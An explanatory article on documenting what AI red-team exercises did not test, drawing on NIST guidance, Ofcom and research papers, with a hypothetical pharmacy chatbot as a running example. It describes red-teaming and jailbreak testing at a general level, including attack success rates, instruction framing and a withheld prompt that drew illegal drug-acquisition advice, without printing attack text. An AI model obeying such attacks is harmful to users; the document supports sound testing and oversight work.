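# Stating what an AI red-team exercise did not test

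## What a red-team exercise covers and what a coverage statement says

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it can cause harm. In a red-team exercise, people, automated tools or both spend a limited time trying to make a system behave in harmful or unsafe ways, and they record what happens. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it from a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through American Cold War simulations and computer security to AI.

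No red-team exercise tests everything. A coverage statement is the part of a red-team report where the testers say what they tested, what they did not test, and why. Readers who rely on the results need it because a list of findings does not show what the testers left untested.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers first decide which risks, languages, types of input, routes of access and model versions to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI then picks testers to suit the risks it wants to examine, decides which version of the model they will get, and gives them an interface and written instructions. Each tester documents findings, usually in a set format that covers the prompt and the response, the category of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating.

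The organisers can use such records to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour sought. A clean result means that a set of attempts produced no harmful output. Outsiders mostly see a summary, often in a system card (some developers call it a model card), the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

Red-team exercises vary widely in who or what does the attacking and in how long testing lasts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found teams of hand-picked experts, crowds of paid online workers or visitors to a live event, and language models set to attack other language models. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the six exercises reportedly involved six to seven months of testing before release.

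All of this is called red-teaming, but the term has no settled meaning. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, most participants agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some disagreed, and participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC began work on a specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which is planned to include definitions and terminology. For now, a reader can infer almost nothing about what testers did from the bare claim that a company "red-teamed" its model.

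### Exercises and benchmarks

A benchmark is a standardised test that gives many models the same tasks so that evaluators can compare their scores. A red team can adapt to the system it is testing, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count as a key advantage over benchmarks. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that during OpenAI's testing of speech in GPT-4o, testers found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. A list of questions prepared beforehand would have caught this only if its writer had anticipated it.

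A red-team exercise's coverage is harder to see than a benchmark's. A benchmark's task list shows what it leaves out, but an exercise has no such list unless the testers keep one. Testers also tend to concentrate their attempts where attacks work. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues (2024) studied, some testers who were short on time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Areas that take more effort to attack may have gone untested.

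The 2026 paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that automated approaches blur the line between the two methods. Developers also turn one into the other. OpenAI, for example, used red-teamers' prompts for its image generator DALL-E 3 as seeds for repeatable automated tests. Gaps in the original prompts can carry over to the automated tests. If no tester wrote a prompt in Polish, there is no Polish seed until someone notices and adds one.

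### Why every exercise is partial

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain wants to offer its customers an AI assistant. The chain is worried about five risk areas: unsafe dosing advice, leaks of customer records, help with getting controlled drugs illegally, harmful replies to people in a suicidal crisis, and false claims about vaccines. Customers will write or speak to the assistant in English, Spanish, Polish or Vietnamese.

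Users can type, send a photo of a pill packet, or talk. Text, images and audio are modalities, or types of input or output. Users can use the website chat or a phone app, and partner clinics can connect their own software through a programming interface. These routes are called deployment surfaces. An agent that can use tools, for instance to place an order, would be another deployment surface.

A combination is one risk area tested in one language and one modality, on one deployment surface. The pharmacy has five risk areas, four languages, three modalities and three surfaces, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. Over two weeks, six testers make 400 attempts in each of three risk areas (dosing, customer records and controlled drugs), all in typed English on the website, and then try dosing questions 30 times in Spanish. They have tested four of the 180 combinations.

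More testers could test more combinations, but each combination can be worded in endless ways, and results from one model version may not hold for the next. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a 2025 paper on public red-teaming, describes "coverage" as a comprehensive view of a system's whole "harm surface" and treats it as the main objective of the practice. That is a reasonable aim, but a two-week exercise would fall far short of it.

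The tested part is not a random sample either. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, match regulatory requirements or have already caused public controversy. The wording of the testers' instructions also matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks and targets from plain chat models to deployed agents. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, varying the instructions but keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attack success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown, but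 the paper's broader conclusion that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery" does not depend on it.

### The five fields

A coverage statement records those decisions under five fields. The pharmacy's could look like this.

| Field | What belongs there | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | The harms that testers tried to produce, and the relevant ones they did not | Tested: dosing, customer records, controlled drugs. Not tested: suicidal crisis, vaccines |
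| Languages | The languages of the attempts, set against those that users will use | Tested: English; Spanish for dosing only. Not tested: Polish, Vietnamese |
| Modalities | The types of input and output that testers tried | Tested: typed text. Not tested: photos, voice |
| Deployment surfaces | The routes by which testers reached the model | Tested: website chat. Not tested: phone app, programming interface |
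| Known limitations | Weaknesses in the testing that did take place | Only 30 attempts in Spanish; no tester was a pharmacist |

The "not tested" entries are exclusions, meaning things relevant to the system's use that the testers left out, by choice or because they lacked the means. If the pharmacy has no Icelandic-speaking customers, leaving out Icelandic does not count as an exclusion. A known limitation is a weakness in a test that the testers did run, such as too few attempts or an unrealistic setting.

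A coverage statement needs to give a reason for each exclusion. Perhaps the pharmacy skipped replies to people in crisis because the model's developer had already tested them, and skipped photos because its testing tools handled only text. A reader can challenge the first choice by asking to see the developer's results. Testing photos would require better tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' general safety policies, not red-team reports, but it treats the justification of exclusions as a separate item. On that item, it gave 0% to a policy that excluded nuclear, radiological and other risks without explanation.

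The model version belongs at the head of the statement, not in a field of its own, because it applies to all five fields. A version number alone may not be enough. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for rules at a large machine-learning conference, would have researchers specify whether they evaluated a training checkpoint, a copy with its refusals relaxed or the production configuration, and which surrounding components, such as monitoring, were in place. CSET observes that most exercises examine a model in isolation from the larger systems companies build around it. If the pharmacy's testers had attacked the model alone, their results would be weak evidence of how safe the website is, because there the model can look up customer records.

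### Four admissions that belong apart

A section headed "Limitations" in a red-team report can hold four quite different admissions. Two of them are coverage gaps.

*Not tested* is the plain one. Nobody sent the pharmacy's assistant a photo, so the exercise supplies no evidence about photos in either direction.

An area *tested too thinly to conclude anything* is easier to miss, because the report will contain a result for it. The 30 Spanish attempts produced no unsafe dosing advice, so the pharmacy could truthfully report zero failures. Suppose the assistant gives unsafe advice once in every 100 such attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, so a dangerous assistant would usually pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that at this failure rate a tester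 needs 299 prompts to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the system below 5%. The 400 English attempts on customer records meet that standard, but would be too few for a leak that happens once in 1,000 attempts, so whether testing is too thin depends on the claim. The 30 Spanish attempts belong under known limitations, and they leave a gap in any claim about Spanish safety, just as an untested language does.

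*Tested but withheld from publication* is a gap in what the public can read. The pharmacy's testers found a prompt that got the assistant to explain how to obtain controlled drugs illegally, and the chain has good reason not to publish it. Ahmad and colleagues class exposure of a little-known attack as an information hazard because it can speed up misuse. But if the report omits controlled drugs, an outsider cannot tell whether anyone tested them. The report can avoid this by stating that the test took place, that the details are withheld, and why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators also state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. It cites an investigation of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, as a precedent for describing access limits and the significance of redactions. Under the NeurIPS proposal,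 researchers who cannot release material safely could show it to a qualified confidential panel, and claims that had neither public nor confidential review would carry a visible limit.

*Tested with a remaining problem* means that the testers found a fault and it is still there. In English, 12 of the 400 dosing attempts drew unsafe advice, an attack success rate of 3%. After the chain changed the assistant's instructions, the testers made 400 new attempts, and two succeeded. More testing will not remove the fault, so somebody has to repair it, accept it or hold back the product. All six exercises in the survey by Feffer and colleagues (2024) found problematic behaviour, but the published accounts often made it difficult to tell whether the developers had dealt with it sufficiently.

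Confusing a finding with a gap leads people to do the wrong work. A manager who mistakes the dosing fault for a gap will order more tests of something the testers already understand, while one who treats the zero for Spanish as a finding won't order the Spanish tests that are still needed.

### Who reads about the gaps

The person deciding whether to release the system has the most immediate use for a coverage statement and needs it before making the decision. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. Knowing about a gap is most useful to this reader when the gap corresponds to something the company can switch off. The pharmacy, for example, could launch without photo uploads and add them after testing them.

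Business customers want to find their own use case in the statement. A clinic that connects through the API should be able to see within a minute that nobody tested that route. Feffer and colleagues (2024) want reports to identify significant risk areas that the team knowingly did not probe, largely so that such readers can judge whether the harms investigated are relevant to their own case.

According to Kaur, regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the primary empirical basis for oversight, while Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test. A regulator therefore needs to know why something was excluded and, above all, whether it was never tested or the results were withheld, because the regulator can ask to see withheld results in confidence but can only request a test that never took place.

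Researchers need enough detail to repeat the work or continue from where it stopped, including the instructions, attempt counts and model versions. Feffer and colleagues (2026) call results published without their instructions "uninterpretable". That is a little strong for a single reproduced failure but fair for an attack success rate.

Journalists often read the results in a press release with room for only a sentence or two, so they will not see a gap recorded in an appendix. CSET also warns that people often treat red-teaming as a guarantee when it is only an indicator. The pharmacy would do better to state the result and its limits in the same sentence: "In 400 typed English attempts on our website, testers obtained no customer records; they did not test the phone app, voice, photos or other languages for this risk."

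## What published guidance asks testers to write down

Official guidance, most of it voluntary, covers some parts of a coverage statement. The US standards agency, NIST, asks organisations to document the risks they do not measure. An international group of government bodies tells evaluators to acknowledge what their tests leave out, but its instructions do not apply to red-teaming. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has described what is hard to test by red-teaming but does not require anyone to report it. A company could follow much of this guidance without publishing anything about what it did not test.

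### NIST's rule on unmeasured risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Eighteen months later it added a companion for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or other content), titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024). A profile applies the general framework to one setting or technology.

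The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation identifies its risks under "map", assesses them under "measure" and decides what to do about them under "manage". NIST lists outcomes an organisation should reach for each function and suggests actions for each outcome.

MEASURE 1.1 is the outcome most directly relevant to exclusions. Under it, the organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and properly documents the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured".

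That wording covers both risks a team chose not to test and risks it lacked the means to test. The pharmacy chain from the earlier example chose not to test replies to people in a suicidal crisis because the model's developer had already done so. If it also skipped false claims about vaccines because nobody on the team could judge the answers, both risks would belong in the record. The instruction to start with the most significant risks also gives a reviewer reason to ask why the chain didn't test replies to suicidal customers, since a harmful reply to one is surely among the worst things the assistant could produce.

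In suggested action MS-1.1-009, NIST asks organisations to track and document risks that they cannot measure quantitatively, and to explain why they cannot measure some of them. It gives technological limitations, resource constraints and "trustworthy considerations" as example reasons, but does not explain the last phrase in the action.

MEASURE 1.1 covers risks that an organisation *will not* measure, but the request for reasons in MS-1.1-009, which supports it, covers only risks the organisation *cannot* measure. Under a literal reading, the pharmacy would have to explain the missing vaccine tests but could list suicidal crisis as untested without giving a reason. Yet readers need an explanation more when the organisation could have run the test.

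In another respect, the word "quantitatively" makes the action broader than it first appears. A small team of specialists might test a risk and find serious failures without making enough attempts to estimate reliably how often they occur. That risk still belongs on the list. The pharmacy's 30 dosing attempts in Spanish are arguably also too few for a reliable estimate, which would put that risk on the list too.

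MS-1.1-009 ends with an instruction to include unmeasured risks in "marginal risks". Marginal risk usually means the risk a system adds to what people already face without it. For example, customers can already find false claims about vaccines on the web, so the pharmacy would want to know how much risk its assistant adds. If it has not measured the added risk, it cannot enter it as zero. The action includes no method for counting an unmeasured risk, and a written judgement is probably the best most teams can offer.

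NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses, so organisations can pick out the ones they need. MS-1.1-009 covers "all GAI risks" (GAI means generative AI), but its only tag is "Information Integrity", the category for misleading content and disinformation. A team that filters the list for privacy or dangerous content would miss it.

### What else the profile asks for

A list of unmeasured risks leaves out much of what an exercise did not test. The pharmacy has five risk areas, each with 36 combinations of language, modality and deployment surface, or 180 in total. It did not measure two of the risks, which account for 72 combinations. It measured the other three by testing four of their 108 combinations. Listing only the unmeasured risks would therefore omit 104 untested combinations, including every question a customer might ask by voice about a dose.

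MEASURE 2.5 partly closes this gap. It is where NIST asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Those conditions may differ from the conditions of a red-team exercise. However, NIST addresses testing directly in MS-2.5-001, a suggested action under the same outcome, by warning organisations against extrapolating a system's performance or capabilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments".

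The pharmacy should therefore not treat 400 typed English attempts on its website as evidence about spoken Vietnamese on the phone app. In an appendix, NIST warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and that jailbreaking tests, which try to get around a model's safeguards, may not systematically assess validity or reliability.

NIST covers known limitations under a different outcome. In MS-2.13-001, it asks organisations to measure or estimate the biases and statistical variance in their metrics and in "structured human feedback processes", and to document them. Elsewhere in the profile, it gives red-teaming as an example of structured human feedback. The pharmacy would therefore have to record how much its Spanish result could vary by chance and whether its choice of testers skewed what they found. In the appendix, NIST also links the quality of red-teaming to the team's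 background and expertise, so the pharmacy should also record that no tester was a pharmacist.

MS-2.8-002 asks organisations to document the instructions they gave to red-teamers or data annotators. A reader who has the instructions can see which harms the organisers told testers to look for and which they never mentioned. Another reason to keep the instructions is that success rates changed with their wording in the simulated attacks described earlier.

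Still, instructions show only what the organisers intended. If the pharmacy told its testers to try vaccine questions "if time allows", only a log of attempts would show whether anyone did. If nobody thought of photos, the instructions will not list them as an exclusion. To find that kind of gap, someone has to compare the instructions with how customers will actually use the product.

NIST includes differences in performance between languages in its description of harmful bias, and it notes that AI systems can produce several kinds of output and offer many kinds of user interface. But it does not ask organisations, in any action under "measure" or "manage", to list the languages, modalities or surfaces that their tests left out. A careful team can infer that duty from MEASURE 2.5, but it is easy to miss in a hurry.

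The profile's overview of risks comes close to what a coverage statement should do, because it briefly states what NIST left out, why, and whether that might change. NIST says it focused on risks that already had empirical evidence, did not consider speculative risks from more advanced future systems, and may add risks in later updates.

### The revision of the framework and NIST's newer drafts

MEASURE 1.1 is part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is being revised, according to a notice on its web edition. The notice also mentions the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

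The deletions that the White House ordered do not affect the rule on unmeasured risks, but the revision could go further. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offers version 1.0 for download and lists the 2024 profile for generative AI, so the existing wording remains the text to cite for now. A coverage statement that relies on the rule should give the version and date.

NIST has also begun writing guidance on particular kinds of test. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST also invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, including business decision-makers and procurement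 specialists, and asked which important practices were missing. These readers are well placed to notice when a report omits their use case.

Red-teaming is a different method, so the draft's reporting guidance would apply to the pharmacy only if the pharmacy turned its red-team prompts into a fixed automated test, as OpenAI did with prompts for DALL-E 3. In the same announcement, NIST said it expected to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

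In November 2026, NIST published a draft on another type of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with, say, an ordinary internet search. An uplift study can show whether a model helps people do something dangerous, but it does not replace a red-team exercise. The 2024 profile is still the NIST text that deals with red-teamers' records.

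### An instruction to acknowledge exclusions, for other kinds of test

The clearest instruction to state what was not tested comes from *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI systems built by someone else. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya.

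Evaluators should first decide why they are running a test, then define the "measurement construct", the specific ability or concept they want to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says this definition should specify the scope and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". It explains that a precise construct limits the claims anyone can make from the results.

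This ties exclusions to claims more closely than NIST's rule on unmeasured risks does. If the pharmacy defined its construct as "the safety of our assistant", its tests would cover only a small part of it. It could instead define the construct as "whether typed English questions on our website can produce unsafe dosing advice". That definition makes the exclusions easy to list: other languages, photos, voice, the phone app and the programming interface. The words "any excluded aspects" cover all of these, whereas MEASURE 1.1 refers only to risks and "trustworthiness characteristics", NIST's term for qualities such as safety and privacy.

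This advice, however, covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes "red-team testing" from the document's scope, including the parts that evaluators can automate, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes tests of AI agents, uplift studies, and the interpretation of results. It directs evaluators to other published guidance on agents and uplift, but not on red-teaming. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes a list of key practices and open questions from the same group, which is also about automated evaluations.

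A red team can borrow the instruction, as long as it does not claim that the network requires it. A reasonable objection is that evaluators settle a benchmark's scope before they ask the first question, while red-teamers change direction as they learn what works, so a list of exclusions written on the first day may be wrong by the end. For instance, the pharmacy might plan to test only English, then add Spanish in the second week after a tester notices something odd.

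The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who revise their prompts or scoring between runs to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A red team could treat its scope the same way and keep dated entries for anything it added or dropped. Readers could then tell a planned exclusion from one the team made because it ran out of time.

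The network also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score. Automated red-teaming carries the same danger, because a program can check whether a reply contains a customer's phone number much more easily than it can judge whether a reply would harm someone in distress. A team that left out a risk because its software could not grade the answers should record that reason.

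According to a footnote in the document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility.

### What Ofcom found that red-teaming struggles to reach

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is a discussion paper from Ofcom, the United Kingdom's online safety regulator. To prepare it, Ofcom interviewed experts, talked to firms that had run red-teaming exercises, reviewed the literature and took part in exercises itself. Ofcom states that the paper is not formal guidance and does not require or recommend specific actions, though Ofcom may later consider recommending red-teaming in its codes of practice.

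Ofcom describes four stages of red teaming: setting up the team and its objectives, attacking the model, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings "and potentially publishing the results". Firms can therefore choose whether to publish. The good practices Ofcom highlights include defining the harm clearly, choosing metrics for the results, and keeping the option to cancel a launch if the model proves too vulnerable. Readers can see from a clear definition of the harm what the team set out to test, but they still have to work out for themselves what falls outside it.

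The paper's account of red-teaming's limits is more useful for a coverage statement. Ofcom notes that models producing audio, video or several kinds of output are harder to test because each prompt yields more material to review. That could explain why a team left out a modality. Reviewers may miss or misjudge harmful content, and automated classifiers also make mistakes. Exercises often take place in controlled settings that do not match real use. A team can say which of these known limitations affected its own work.

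Ofcom points out that possessing, showing, distributing or making child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so a firm cannot directly test whether its model produces such material without risking prosecution. In NIST's terms, this is a risk that the firm cannot measure, for legal rather than technical or financial reasons. If a report omits it, readers may assume that the model passed a test or that the firm never considered the risk. A sentence explaining the legal bar prevents both mistakes and prompts readers to ask what indirect checks the firm ran.

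Copying such a list of limits into a report is risky because the limits may be too general. "Red-teaming does not fully match real-world use" is true of every exercise, so readers learn nothing from it about this one. They can act on a specific limitation, such as "We tested the website chat with order lookup switched off."

### The requests compared

The table compares the three most relevant documents against the five fields. It covers the actions under "measure" and "manage" in the NIST document, the instructions on defining objectives in the network's document, and the key findings in Ofcom's paper.

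| | NIST, 2024 profile | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to red-teaming | Yes | No, automated evaluations only | Yes |
| Risk areas | Document unmeasured risks; give reasons for those that the organisation cannot measure | Acknowledge "any excluded aspects" | Define the harm under test; some illegal content is off limits |
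| Languages | No separate request for exclusions | Within "any excluded aspects" | No request |
| Modalities | No separate request for exclusions | Within "any excluded aspects" | Notes that audio and video are harder to test |
| Deployment surfaces | No separate request; document limits of generalisation | Within "any excluded aspects" | Notes that test settings may not match real use |
| Known limitations | Document bias and statistical variance | Discuss limitations and design trade-offs | Describes common ones, such as reviewer error |
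| Record or publish | Record | No audience specified for exclusions | Publication optional |
| Binding | No | No | No |

NIST and the network both ask testers to write down what they did not test. Ofcom's key findings encourage firms to be clear about what they are testing and describe what tends to go wrong, but they do not ask for exclusions.

Researchers have asked for more, mostly in published reports. Feffer and colleagues (2024) want a red-team report to name the significant risk areas that the team knowingly left out. This is close to MEASURE 1.1 but is meant for outside readers. Like the other researchers' proposals described earlier, it is not binding.

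Developers, leaderboards and benchmark papers report results in incompatible formats. If two reports do not mention Polish, a reader cannot tell whether both teams skipped it or one team tested it but its report format had no place to record this.

### Recording a gap and publishing it

The verb NIST uses most often is "document", which does not mean "disclose". An organisation documents an exclusion by writing it down where its own staff can find it, and publishes it by letting customers, researchers and the public read it too. A middle option is to share it confidentially, for instance with a regulator or a business customer.

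In the profile, NIST asks organisations to document unmeasured risks, but its requests to share or publish information don't mention those risks. It asks organisations to share pre-release test results with relevant people, such as those who approve the release (MS-2.3-003), and to publish reports on the system's performance, the feedback they received and the improvements they made (MG-4.2-001). It also asks them to share transparency reports, inside and outside the organisation, on the steps they took to update the system (MG-4.1-005).

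The pharmacy could do all of this conscientiously, and its partner clinics would still not know that nobody had tested vaccine claims. An internal file would record the gap, the release manager would have seen the test results, and a public report would describe how the assistant had improved.

This creates a problem for other parts of NIST's advice. MG-3.1-003 asks organisations that use someone else's model to reassess its risks if they put it to uses that the initial testing did not evaluate, and MG-3.1-005 asks them to review documents such as system cards. Both actions apply to the pharmacy, because it built its assistant on a developer's model. But it cannot know which uses the developer did not evaluate unless the developer tells it. Buyers need this information to follow NIST's advice, which is a strong argument for publishing exclusions, or at least passing them on to customers.

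Companies have reasons to keep some of the record private. An internal file can contain the exact prompts that worked, and a company may fear that a published list of untested areas will guide attackers, or count against it in court if something goes wrong. The worry about attackers is more convincing for details than for broad categories, because anyone can try speaking to the pharmacy's assistant, whether or not the chain discloses that it never tested voice. The legal worry is harder to dismiss, although a court might well see the internal record anyway.

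A company needs a record before it publishes anything. A log of attempts leaves out what testers considered and rejected, and people soon forget their reasons. In MG-1.3-001, NIST asks organisations to document the trade-offs and decisions behind risks they consider tolerable, and mentions releasing a system in stages as one approach. If the pharmacy launches without photo uploads because nobody has tested them, the next product manager can learn from an entry made at the time why the feature is off.

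Voluntary guidance can also become binding through contracts. A clinic could write MEASURE 1.1 into its contract with the pharmacy, and the pharmacy could do the same with the model's developer. In the UK, Ofcom notes that the Online Safety Act already requires regulated services, such as social media platforms and search engines, to assess the risks of the generative AI features that the Act covers. A red-team record could support that assessment, although Ofcom's paper does not require services to keep one.

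## Recording which risk areas were left out

A team can record the risks it skipped only if it starts from a list of risks it could have tested. The pharmacy chain based its five risk areas on its own concerns, so a harm that nobody there had thought of would not appear in its report, even as untested. A published list includes some of those harms because outsiders wrote it without this product in mind.

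### Marking a published list

The twelve risks in the 2024 profile for generative AI from NIST make a workable starting list. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the list before testing begins, and record its title and version. A team that chooses afterwards can pick whichever list best fits what it happened to test.
2. Under each heading, write down the harms that this product could cause. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports a criticism that popular lists are too general for most exercises, because norms and values differ from one setting to another.
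3. After testing, mark each heading as tested, partly tested or excluded. "Tested" means that the team attempted every harm it wrote under the heading, often enough to support a conclusion.
4. Give a reason for every heading not marked as tested, and name the person who decided.

The pharmacy's list might look like this. The marks apply to risk areas only, since languages, modalities and deployment surfaces have their own fields.

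| NIST risk | Mark | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Excluded | No expertise: no tester could judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon |
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | Partly tested | Dosing only; no time for other medical advice |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Partly tested | Controlled drugs tested; suicidal crisis left to the model's developer; no time for hateful content |
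| Data privacy | Tested | Customer records |
| Environmental impacts | Excluded | Red-teaming cannot measure them |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Excluded | No time to compare answers across customer groups |
| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance) | Excluded | No valid method within a two-week exercise |
| Information integrity | Excluded | No expertise: nobody could judge claims about vaccines |
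| Information security | Excluded | Outside the contract: a security firm tests the website |
| Intellectual property | Excluded | Judged irrelevant: the assistant gives only short answers about medicines |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Excluded | Judged irrelevant: the assistant cannot produce images |
| Value chain (such as poorly vetted suppliers) | Excluded | Outside the contract: the purchasing department vets suppliers |

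The pharmacy excluded nine of the twelve headings. That count looks much worse than the two untested risks in its original statement, although the testing has not changed.

"Partly tested" needs the most explanation. NIST puts advice on illegal activities and recommendations to self-harm under one heading. The pharmacy made 400 attempts involving controlled drugs and none involving replies to suicidal customers, so marking the whole heading "tested" would have hidden what may be the exercise's most serious gap.

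Some headings overlap because NIST names some risks after their outcome and others after their source. A false claim about a vaccine, for example, could go under confabulation or information integrity. The team can use either heading as long as it records which one it chose.

### What each reason tells a reader

Calling a risk area "judged irrelevant" is a claim about how people will use the product, and a reader who knows the users can dispute it. The pharmacy excluded obscene content because NIST defines that risk in terms of imagery and the assistant cannot produce images. That reason will no longer hold if someone adds image generation, so the entry should say that the exclusion applies only while the assistant cannot produce images. Risks judged irrelevant should be listed because the judgement may be wrong, even though a risk with no bearing on the product is not strictly an exclusion.

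Readers learn very little about the risk from the phrase "outside the contract." They also need to know whether whoever commissioned the exercise gave that work to anyone else. The pharmacy's entry mentions a security firm, so a clinic can ask for that firm's results.

The same reason applies when an organiser sets the tasks. In a public exercise that NIST ran in autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled to attack three systems. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organisers asked them to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and TV guide. A lack of privacy findings would be weak evidence that these systems protect privacy, because the tasks were about other risks.

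"No expertise" usually means that the team could have typed the prompts but not judged the replies. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that covering the range of possible harms takes diverse backgrounds and domain expertise. In *STAR*, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) used medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge replies in their own fields, and members of a demographic group to judge attacks on that group. The researchers could not recruit enough people for the labels "non-binary", "Asian and male" and "Hispanic and male", and reported that they had covered those groups less fully.

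Funding and recruitment can often close a gap in the testers' expertise. Until then, readers should remember that an attacker may have the expertise the testers lacked.

A lack of legal clearance calls for a different remedy. Feffer and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out. Although they excluded models rather than risks, their account shows the details to record, namely whom they asked, what happened and how it narrowed their results. The companies could have removed that obstacle by giving permission, but the criminal law on child sexual abuse material, which Ofcom discusses, is a much harder limit.

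If no valid method exists for testing a risk, more testers and more time will not help. NIST says that some risks are hard to estimate because generative AI has so many users, uses, inputs and outputs, and because the science of measuring AI is immature. The pharmacy cannot learn in two weeks whether customers will come to trust the assistant over their doctor. A reader needs other evidence for that, such as monitoring after launch.

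Red-teaming a chatbot can't measure environmental impacts such as a data centre's electricity use, but other methods can. The entry for this risk area should name the method that would work.

Of the reasons for leaving out a risk area, "no time" deserves the most scrutiny, because the team could have run the test. It means somebody ranked this risk below the others, and the record should include that ranking. If the launch date left too little time, the person approving the release can move the date.

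### What a different list would hide

Lists of AI harms group the same harms differently. Feffer and colleagues (2026) based their experiment on a 2024 taxonomy by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, which puts suicide under physical harm and self-harm under psychological harm. If the pharmacy had used that taxonomy, it would have found its missing crisis tests under two headings. The taxonomy also puts copyright loss under autonomy harm, whereas NIST gives intellectual property its own heading. A team using the taxonomy could therefore mark autonomy harm as "tested" and hide the fact that nobody had tried to extract a copyrighted text.

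NIST's list has gaps too. It covers only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and none of its twelve headings is devoted to AI agents taking unauthorised actions. If the pharmacy let its assistant place orders, the team could mark all twelve without asking whether the assistant might order something the customer didn't want.

For this reason the list needs a thirteenth line, "Other". In an exercise by the AI company Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reviewers tagged a small share of the transcripts by type of harm. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying, but "Other" was also common. The paper concludes that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be comprehensive.

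A report needs to mark which risks on its list were tested, as well as name the list. At CAMLIS 2024, a security conference, testers attacked office software from four providers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* says they worked from six risk categories derived from "a leading AI risk typology", and that one aim was to assess the NIST profile. It does not name the six categories or explain why the organisers chose them, so a reader can't tell which risks the organisers dropped.

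### How instructions change what testers find

Testers work from their instructions, so choosing a list of risk areas does not determine what they will attempt. Feffer and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this in their review and simulated attacks. Of the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, 38 had human attackers and 190 were automated.

They found thirteen ways instructions vary. Four concern the text: how narrowly it defines the domain, how long it is, whether it includes examples, and whether it defines harm. Five concern the testers: their expertise, their role, the conduct rules they must follow, their incentives, and whether they work at the same time. The remaining four are the system and surface under attack, the way testers or organisers judge success, the format of the findings, and the limits on time or queries.

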